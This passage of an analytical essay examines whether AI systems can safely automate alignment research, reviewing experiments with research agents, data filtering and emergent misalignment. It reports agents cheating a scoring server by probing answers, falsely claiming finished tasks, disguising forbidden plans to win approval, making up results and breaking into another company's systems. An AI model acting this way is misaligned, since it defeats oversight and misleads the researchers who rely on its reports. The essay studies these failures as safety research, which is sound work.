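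Non-experts could try to judge a set of connected studies with AI help, using different forms of debate or teamwork. If they regularly reached the experts' conclusions, the method would have helped them judge research better than they could alone. If they failed, that would be a bad sign for experts who hope to supervise superhuman research the same way. It would be less worrying for the plan to build an alignment MVP, where the gap between the reviewers and the AI is smaller.

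Another idea is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. If it failed, people would have to go back to weighing the whole collection. If it succeeded, they would have much less to read, but the new studies might repeat a mistake that all the old ones shared.

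The most direct test is to have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers with AI help can find them. The post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them, though its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands. Reviewers who miss fairly simple errors shouldn't be expected to catch subtle ones. If they find nearly all the errors, that is good evidence that they can catch the kinds the test included. The test should therefore include missing information, such as an unreported failed experiment, since this was the only kind of error that got past every system in Litvak's study.

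## Whether a system can be skilled at alignment tasks and lack dangerous abilities

Even with good tests of research, the engineering argument would fail if only a dangerously broad system could do the research. In current experiments, the AIs that debate, criticise and review research are nearly all general language models assigned a single task, and the narrow assignment doesn't remove their other abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face the previous month while working on a cybersecurity evaluation.

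Narrow assignments, such as Drexler's services with their fixed budgets and limited permissions, would still give any system fewer chances to do harm. But those limits have to hold against everything the system can do, and they matter much less if the system lacks the dangerous abilities.

### Which tasks need which abilities

Four abilities matter most here. Long-range planning would let a system pursue a harmful aim over weeks. Knowledge of its own situation would help it tell a test from real use. An understanding of people would help it mislead its reviewers, and skill in computer security would help it escape from the computers that hold it. These abilities are much more dangerous together. A system that can find security holes but can't plan beyond the next minute is dangerous mainly when someone who can plan further ahead uses it.

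Alignment tasks differ a lot in how much of each ability they need. The entries below are rough estimates, since nobody has measured them.

| Task | Long-range planning | Knowledge of its own situation | Understanding of people | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code to record a model's activations | Little | None | None | Little |
| Prove a stated theorem | Only within the proof | None | None | None |
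| Lower a measured rate of flattery | Little | Little | Some | None |
| Find out what a lie detector responds to | A few experiments ahead | Little | Some | None |
| Search another model for bad behaviour | Some | Some | Much | Often much |
| Design a secure container for an untrusted AI | Some | Some | Some | Much |
| Judge whether the next system is scheming | Much | Much | Much | Much |

Coding and theorem proving require few dangerous abilities. Searching for bad behaviour requires more, because a system that looks for ways to make another model deceive people has to come up with deceptions. Likewise, listing the ways out of a secure container requires knowing how to escape it. Bowkis and colleagues expect even the first research agents to do this kind of work.

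Developers could give these tasks to separate systems, so that the system with security knowledge has little knowledge of people. Separating abilities is much harder for the final judgement about scheming, which involves imagining how a system with all four abilities would behave. At first people would make that judgement themselves, so Narrow could hold for as long as they keep making it.

### Topics that models have already met

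People who worry about AIs studying subjects like psychology and computer security often prefer to use AI for narrower science, such as finding ways to enhance human researchers. Carlsmith agrees that the narrower topics are an advantage of these plans, but he thinks the plans generally require people to hold back AI development a great deal. Most of them, with the exception of digital copies of human brains, also produce researchers who lack an AI's advantages, because people can't be copied or run at ten times normal speed.

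Carlsmith is right that leading models have already been trained on internet text about dangerous subjects, but reading about a skill is different from practising it. A model that has read a thousand accounts of fraud may still be bad at committing it, while one that developers reward for months for finding ways to deceive people probably won't be. Carlsmith's point also assumes that developers will keep training models on ordinary internet text, but they could change the training data.

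### Where skill at fuzzy work comes from

Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at mathematics and code because a computer can mark the answers. Fuzzy work, such as judging how far an experiment applies to a future model, can't be marked this way. One hope for building a narrow system that does such work is that skill at the checkable tasks will carry over.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was 90% confident of having AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one small fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that AI would manage those too, because he already saw substantial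 transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. If he was wrong, he expected many skills to transfer but not all.

Amodei also thinks transfer comes from training on a broad range of material, which is a difficulty for Narrow. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a small range of text, mostly fiction as he recalls, and didn't become much better at predicting other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model could continue the list by roughly working out how the two were related, though nobody had taught it to. Amodei expects the same to happen as companies extend their practice tasks from mathematics contests to code and then to many other jobs. He says the aim is for the model to generalise, rather than to cover every skill.

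Whether or not the transfer works, a developer doesn't get a narrow system that is good at fuzzy tasks. If he is right, the transfer comes from breadth, so a developer who wanted good judgement about experiments would keep adding subjects until it appeared, and by then the system would be broad. If the transfer fails, the system may stay narrow, but people will have to do the fuzzy work themselves.

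Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the transfer will reach the tasks that matter most. Models already write well, even though writing is a fuzzy task, but they think training on similar tasks explains this better than transfer does. People can usually tell good writing from bad, so models can be trained on human ratings or on their own criticism of their work. That method fails where human ratings are systematically wrong. To rely on transfer there, researchers would need either a theory that predicts what carries over or a better way to grade fuzzy work. Carlsmith also doubts that developers can get general intelligence by training an AI to raise any number that is hard enough to raise. He expects this approach to miss a lot of what developing AI involves in practice.

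Neither side has settled this. Amodei gave Patel no measurements, and he runs a company that benefits if he is right. Bowkis and colleagues explain the same successes differently, but they offer no experiment to test which explanation is correct. Their explanation is slightly better for Narrow, because human ratings could in principle teach one fuzzy skill at a time. For instance, a team might use experts' marks on published papers to train a model only to spot badly designed experiments. But the model would need to be able to read the papers, and developers have so far produced that ability by training on a very broad range of human writing.

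### What specialised systems can do

Some scientific systems are narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, takes a protein's chemical sequence and related sequences as input and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms. It cannot write an email or plan a week's work. AlphaProof, the prover that wrote its Olympiad solutions in Lean, was also built for a single job, but DeepMind started from a language model and used its general model Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean. A year later, the models that reached gold-medal standard were general ones that wrote in ordinary language.

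Narrow tools can still beat general ones at well-defined jobs, including some useful for safety. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed a program to pick out medical words in a huge collection of text. They trained a small language model of 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on educational web pages and built a classifier on it. The classifier scored 0.808 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.794 of a general model six times its size. Further changes raised the score to 0.856.

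But Rathi and Radford used larger general models to produce most of the labels that taught their classifier what counted as medical. AlphaProof's training relied on Gemini in a similar way. In both cases people had also decided beforehand exactly what the tool should do. A narrow system can do that kind of job very well, which is good news for the clearly specified parts of alignment research. These examples don't show that a narrow system could decide which tool to build.

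### Training a model to be ignorant

Developers could also train a broad model but leave dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data.

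O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with questions about the subject. A model could score 46% on the standard test without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

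The ignorance was hard to undo. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, and one of the best quickly failed even when the further training was on harmless encyclopedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much for a determined attacker, though good training material may be expensive. The research data they used and its test questions had together cost more than $200,000 to make.

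When a question came with a summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered well, so they could still use the missing knowledge once somebody supplied it. This is a serious problem for a research assistant, which has to read papers and search for information. A developer could train a narrow system that knew nothing about computer security, then broaden its abilities by asking it to review a security design and giving it the documents it needed.

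Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better in larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. The filtered model did slightly worse in biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep, but no worse in less related subjects.

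They also found that a model can learn to decline questions about a subject it doesn't know. After training to refuse medical questions, a model trained on filtered text refused them about twice as often as one trained on unfiltered text, and it still answered ordinary requests. However, models like this struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. That hardly matters for a chatbot that should avoid medicine altogether, but an alignment researcher needs to make such distinctions within a dangerous subject, for example between a persuasive report and a manipulative one.

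The subjects that matter for alignment are also harder to remove from training data. Facts about making a pathogen more infectious appear in relatively few documents, but people deceive and persuade one another in novels, histories, court reports and ordinary conversations. Even for biology, filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that catches 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of what it removes is dangerous. Researchers are therefore working on ways to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. This might keep more of the useful text, but somebody would still have to decide which knowledge was dangerous.

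The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small share of the training text, so a model trained without that text can't reproduce the fact. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may even need rude text in its training data to learn to avoid rudeness. If so, filtering could produce a system that lacks knowledge of virology, but probably not one that is incapable of deceit.

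### Models that have never read about AI

Filtering might also limit a system's knowledge of its own situation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text, about 9% of the total, along with stories about evil machines. They then gave the model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and had to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the model's own values, a choice an automated alignment researcher might face.

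A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and one trained on text with discussion of AI filtered out chose it 31% of the time. Tice and colleagues reduced the rate much further, to 9%, by leaving that discussion in and adding invented documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text. The documents described situations like those in the test, but the improvement was almost as large on a second set of questions that the documents didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering the text as well made little further difference. After all the models had gone through the same later training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with good examples.

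The results offer some support for Carlsmith's view that AIs can work on alignment even though they have read about its dangers, but the models were small, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a capable agent would do. The results help the engineering argument less. If a model has read about AI takeover and prefers not to take part, its motives make it safer, and Narrow is supposed to make motives matter less. A developer who relies on good examples has also largely given up on keeping the system ignorant.

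### Narrow training with broad effects

Most developers who want a specialised system take a general model and train it further on one task, but this can also make the model misaligned on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, and some said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

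Researchers have since found the effect in many models, but the numbers depend heavily on how they measure it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a common method, in which an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment, so an unpleasant answer that scores 31 isn't counted. It must also score above 50 for coherence, which is meant to exclude gibberish. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues compared 8 models and 13 sets of training data in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and they warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment.

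The effect may be less stable than the first results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the answers in the training data largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how its answers to particular questions would score afterwards. Developers might eventually be able to use this as a warning.

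For alignment research, the most relevant case is a model that has learned to cheat on tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking in code. It gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger than in a comparison model trained without the cheating. A team that looked only at the main test score could have missed this change. Cheating is fairly common in recent models. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

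The size and duration of these effects are still unclear, but they happen often enough to be a problem for Narrow. Training a general model on one task leaves its other abilities in place and may change how it uses them. This couldn't happen to AlphaFold, which has no conversational character for the training to change. Anyone who turns a general model into a specialised researcher therefore has to test it on tasks far outside its speciality.

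### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no goals. One part would produce theories to explain the available data. Another would estimate how likely each answer to a question is by working out what each theory implies and giving more weight to the more probable theories.

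Bengio and colleagues would use it partly as a guard. Before another AI acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and people block the action if the chance is too high. If D is the data, *a* the action and T₁, T₂ and so on are the theories, the estimate is

P(harm | *a*, D) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | D) × P(harm | *a*, Tᵢ).

Suppose, for illustration, that one theory is 98% likely to be true and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival is 2% likely and implies a 50% chance. The estimated risk is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 1.1%. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate 0.1%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and others, takes a more cautious approach. It derives limits on the risk by searching for the most worrying theory that remains plausible given the data.

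Such a system could do a lot of alignment research. It could suggest rival explanations of what a lie detector responds to, and estimate which experiment would best distinguish them. It might also help combine evidence. In the example of ten studies that might share a false assumption, it would treat the shared flaw as one more theory with its own probability. But its estimate would be right only if it thought of that theory, and nobody can list every possible theory or do the full calculation. Developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the calculation, and would then need evidence that the network had not acquired goals during training.

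People would have to define harm for the system, which raises the problem of manipulation again. They would also have to run the experiments, or let another AI run them. Predicting harm well takes a detailed understanding of people, computer security and other AIs, so the Scientist AI wouldn't be the narrow system that the engineering argument requires. Its safety would depend on its lack of goals. Somebody could undermine that safety fairly easily by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having a simple program carry out the answers.

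### Outputs that carry proofs

People can worry less about a system's abilities if they don't have to trust what it produces. George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* described this idea for ordinary software. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys a stated safety rule, such as never reading memory that belongs to another program. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the checker can be small and simple, and it doesn't matter who wrote the program.

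Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues extended the approach to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to that model. This would be very useful for some alignment work. An AI could write the software that confines another AI and prove that no program inside can reach the network. It could also prove theorems about methods such as debate. A proof checker would presumably have rejected the false theorem in the early version of prover-estimator debate.

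These tasks also suit Narrow better than most. A system whose only output is a proof for a machine to check has few ways to influence anyone, and it doesn't need to know about people to find the proof. Yudkowsky's partial exception for mathematics supports the same conclusion.

But the method can't cover most of the fuzzy work. Nobody knows how to state "this model isn't scheming" as a theorem, and a proof that a program can't reach the network holds only if the hardware behaves as it does in the mathematical model. Carlsmith thinks AIs may eventually produce many theorems relevant to alignment that a computer could check, but he notes that no formal method can show whether a definition captures the idea behind it. If an AI proves that a system never manipulates its users, people still have to decide whether the proof defines manipulation correctly.

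## What AI systems doing alignment research have achieved so far

In most experiments on automated alignment research so far, AIs have tried to raise a benchmark score that people chose in advance, which is a looser test than a proof checker. They have been very good at this. When experts instead judged the quality of whole research papers, the AIs failed.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to train AIs that are more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the humans and trains a stronger one. The weak model often gives wrong answers, so a strong model that copied it perfectly would learn its mistakes too. Researchers want to find a training method that makes the strong model perform better than the weak one.

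Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, S the accuracy of the strong model after learning from that teacher, and C the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers instead. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

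For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents could share findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score without revealing the correct answers. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean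 it is right 79.4% of the time.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Together they worked for 800 hours, about seven times as long as two people would in seven eight-hour days. But their time cost only about $22 an hour, and being able to buy so much of it is a large part of why automation is useful. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data no longer gave an independent check, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

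A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They don't report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely in the Sonnet 4 trial. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

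Some agents cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on one question at a time and checking whether their score went up. If it did, the new prediction was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

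Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the entries it caught. The tricks are a problem for the engineering argument because they probably drew on the same skills as the research. An agent able to work out why a training method fails can also find leaks in a scoring server.

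A more basic limit of PGR is that nobody can calculate C without correct answers. Anthropic hopes that a good enough weak-to-strong method could eventually train AIs to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project has a sensible scope. But those questions have no answer key, so people would have to infer that the method works on them from its success on questions that do have one.

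### Ten failures that already had tests

Weak-to-strong supervision is only a stand-in for controlling a superhuman AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of actual misbehaviour, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then try again, for up to 48 hours in total.

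The score resembles PGR. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each of several benchmarks. They combined these figures using a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

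According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's case for training on many requirements.

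Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. All had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and they had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human ideas.

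Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic calls this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't see how their ideas scored and improve them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the best of so many scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of three points, the top one would score about eight points too high. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer to the agents than the average researcher did.

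The agents seldom needed new ideas. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own answers that didn't flatter, which is a published technique. Starting agents with a human idea didn't help them. But giving agents different starting points helped a lot in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so it isn't clear how much human direction such agents need.

Another trial bears directly on the plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The early version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

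This is encouraging, but the gap between the two models was small, with scores of 156 and 158 on one index. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for Petri, the automated behaviour test that produced the final scores. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, but the experiment measured only these ten failures, so the two procedures didn't serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

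The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from these attempts. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the count could miss tricks that all copies of the model tend to overlook. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning.

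In the blog version of the paper, which has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers only to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and AI judges graded some of the answers. People had also decided what counts as deception, one of the fuzzy steps in the lie-detector project, before the agents started.

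### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no benchmark. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups. These reviewers knew the questions well because their teams had spent months on them.

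One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike the kind it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and further credit for running experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened mainly to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

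The agents started well, with ideas similar to the reviewers' own early ones, but abandoned them after tests too small to show whether they were any good. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one approach after five hours. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

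Criticism from an AI reviewer didn't help the agents much. It rejected every draft over fifteen rounds and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers noticed later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had the time, money and tools to start again but never did, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use reliable AI reviews to train better research agents. But since both papers deserved to be rejected, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would recognise a good one.

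One small result did interest the human reviewers. Training a model on harmful advice can make it broadly misaligned, but training it only on the style of misaligned answers didn't. So the agents found something new, even though they couldn't turn it into a good paper.

The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. When the researchers repeated the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made most of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole AI budget in just over two days. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which might do better.

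The agents' main weakness here was in judging how much an experiment had shown and when to give up on an idea, not in ethics or any other branch of philosophy. This matters for the engineering view because research can require a good deal of fuzzy judgement even without philosophy. The weakness also limits Anthropic's suggestion that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, because trying 150 ideas works well only if something can reliably pick out the best one.

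### OpenAI's research intern

Experiments like these test agents on set tasks, but OpenAI has also published figures on how its researchers use agents in their ordinary work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take an expert several days. Fortune (2026) noted that this was according to OpenAI's own metrics.

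By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. They wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems, but high-level planning made up very little of their output. People still set priorities, judged results and decided what to pursue.

People also had to step in often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes tasks that failed or had unclear outcomes, and it doesn't show whether people were correcting a serious mistake or answering a simple question. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded.

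These figures cover AI research in general and don't separate alignment from work that makes models more capable. They are good evidence that agents can take over a lot of routine research work. But Carlsmith's plan depends on alignment research speeding up as much as the rest, and the figures aren't evidence of that.

### Who chose the question and who judged the answer

| Study | Who chose the problem | Who chose the measure | Who did the work | Who judged the result |
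|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers, using an existing measure | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents | A server that held the correct answers; people ruled out cheating |
| Chen and colleagues, main experiment | The researchers | The researchers, mainly from public benchmarks | Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents for each failure | Scoring programs and AI judges |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of two unpublished papers | The researchers, based on a conference's review form | A Claude Opus 4.8 agent for each question, with helper agents | Authors of the same two papers |
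| OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers, in their daily work | OpenAI | Coding agents, with people stepping in | An AI classifier |

No AI in these studies chose both the problem and the standard for solving it. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. It suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. If that happens, people would still have to do the work that is hardest to check.

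Agents can therefore do a lot of crisp alignment work, at least when somebody has already built a good test. This strongly supports Split and Check for this part of the research. Nobody in these studies asked an agent to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing, how far a result applies to a much more capable model, or whether a body of evidence makes a system safe to use. An alignment MVP would have to make those judgements well, because an undetected error could lead people to trust a dangerous successor.

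The studies do not support Narrow, because all the agents were general models. A much narrower system might be able to tune a training method for flattery, but none of the studies tried to build one. Wen and colleagues' agents read code, invented algorithms and found weaknesses in a scoring system, and it would take a separate experiment to find out which of those abilities the research needed.

Most of the evidence also comes from companies measuring their own products. Researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme ran the Wen and Chen experiments, and OpenAI measured its own intern. Outsiders can repeat the main Anthropic experiments, because both teams released their code and used open models as students, but not the trials on Sonnet 4 and the unreleased version of Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues are more independent of the developers, but the people who judged the agents' papers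 also helped write the study.

### Making interpretability measurable

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might be the next field to be broken into well-defined tasks. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test causal claims directly. For example, a researcher who thinks some part of a network produces lies can change that part and see whether the lies stop.

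Researchers could give agents a score to aim for even without agreeing on what makes a good explanation. They could ask which of a thousand examples would improve a model most if it trained on them, and find the correct answer by trying every example, though this takes a lot of compute. An agent would then develop methods for reading the model's internals, and its score would depend on how much those methods helped a second agent answer new questions accurately and with little compute. This wouldn't work as well for detecting a long-term hidden goal, since that may involve parts of the network that none of the practice questions depend on.

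*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that investigates other models using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one case it suspected from a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. Anthropic also tested the agent on a challenge it had previously given to human teams, which was to uncover something hidden in a model. That challenge had a known answer, but an audit of a new model doesn't, so finding nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the agent missed the problem.

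Tan thinks the bottleneck in this field moved during 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. His system checks whether an agent followed its plan and whether its results can be reproduced and generalize. Those checks should catch many bad experiments, but an agent could pass all of them with a well-run study of an unimportant question.

### Cheating and false claims of success

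How far people can trust research agents also depends on what the agents do when they can't succeed honestly. Developers test this with coding tasks that are impossible as stated. A model should report that it can't do the task, but it can instead tamper with the tests or claim to have finished. In tests like these, according to the company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, measured the GPT-5.5 rate, which was up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

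These rates depend a good deal on the instructions. Telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat reduced its rate from 45% to 12.5%. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, the slightly earlier Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time by default and 20% with such an instruction. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with such an instruction (31.6%) than without one (24%). The coding rates for these Claude models are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If the test was that small, the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 without the instruction would be three attempts.

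Impossible tasks are designed to elicit cheating, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that, in about 0.25% of real coding tasks set by OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. A research programme that ran 10,000 tasks at that rate would have about 25 such incidents, and somebody would have to find them. In its own report on the model, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

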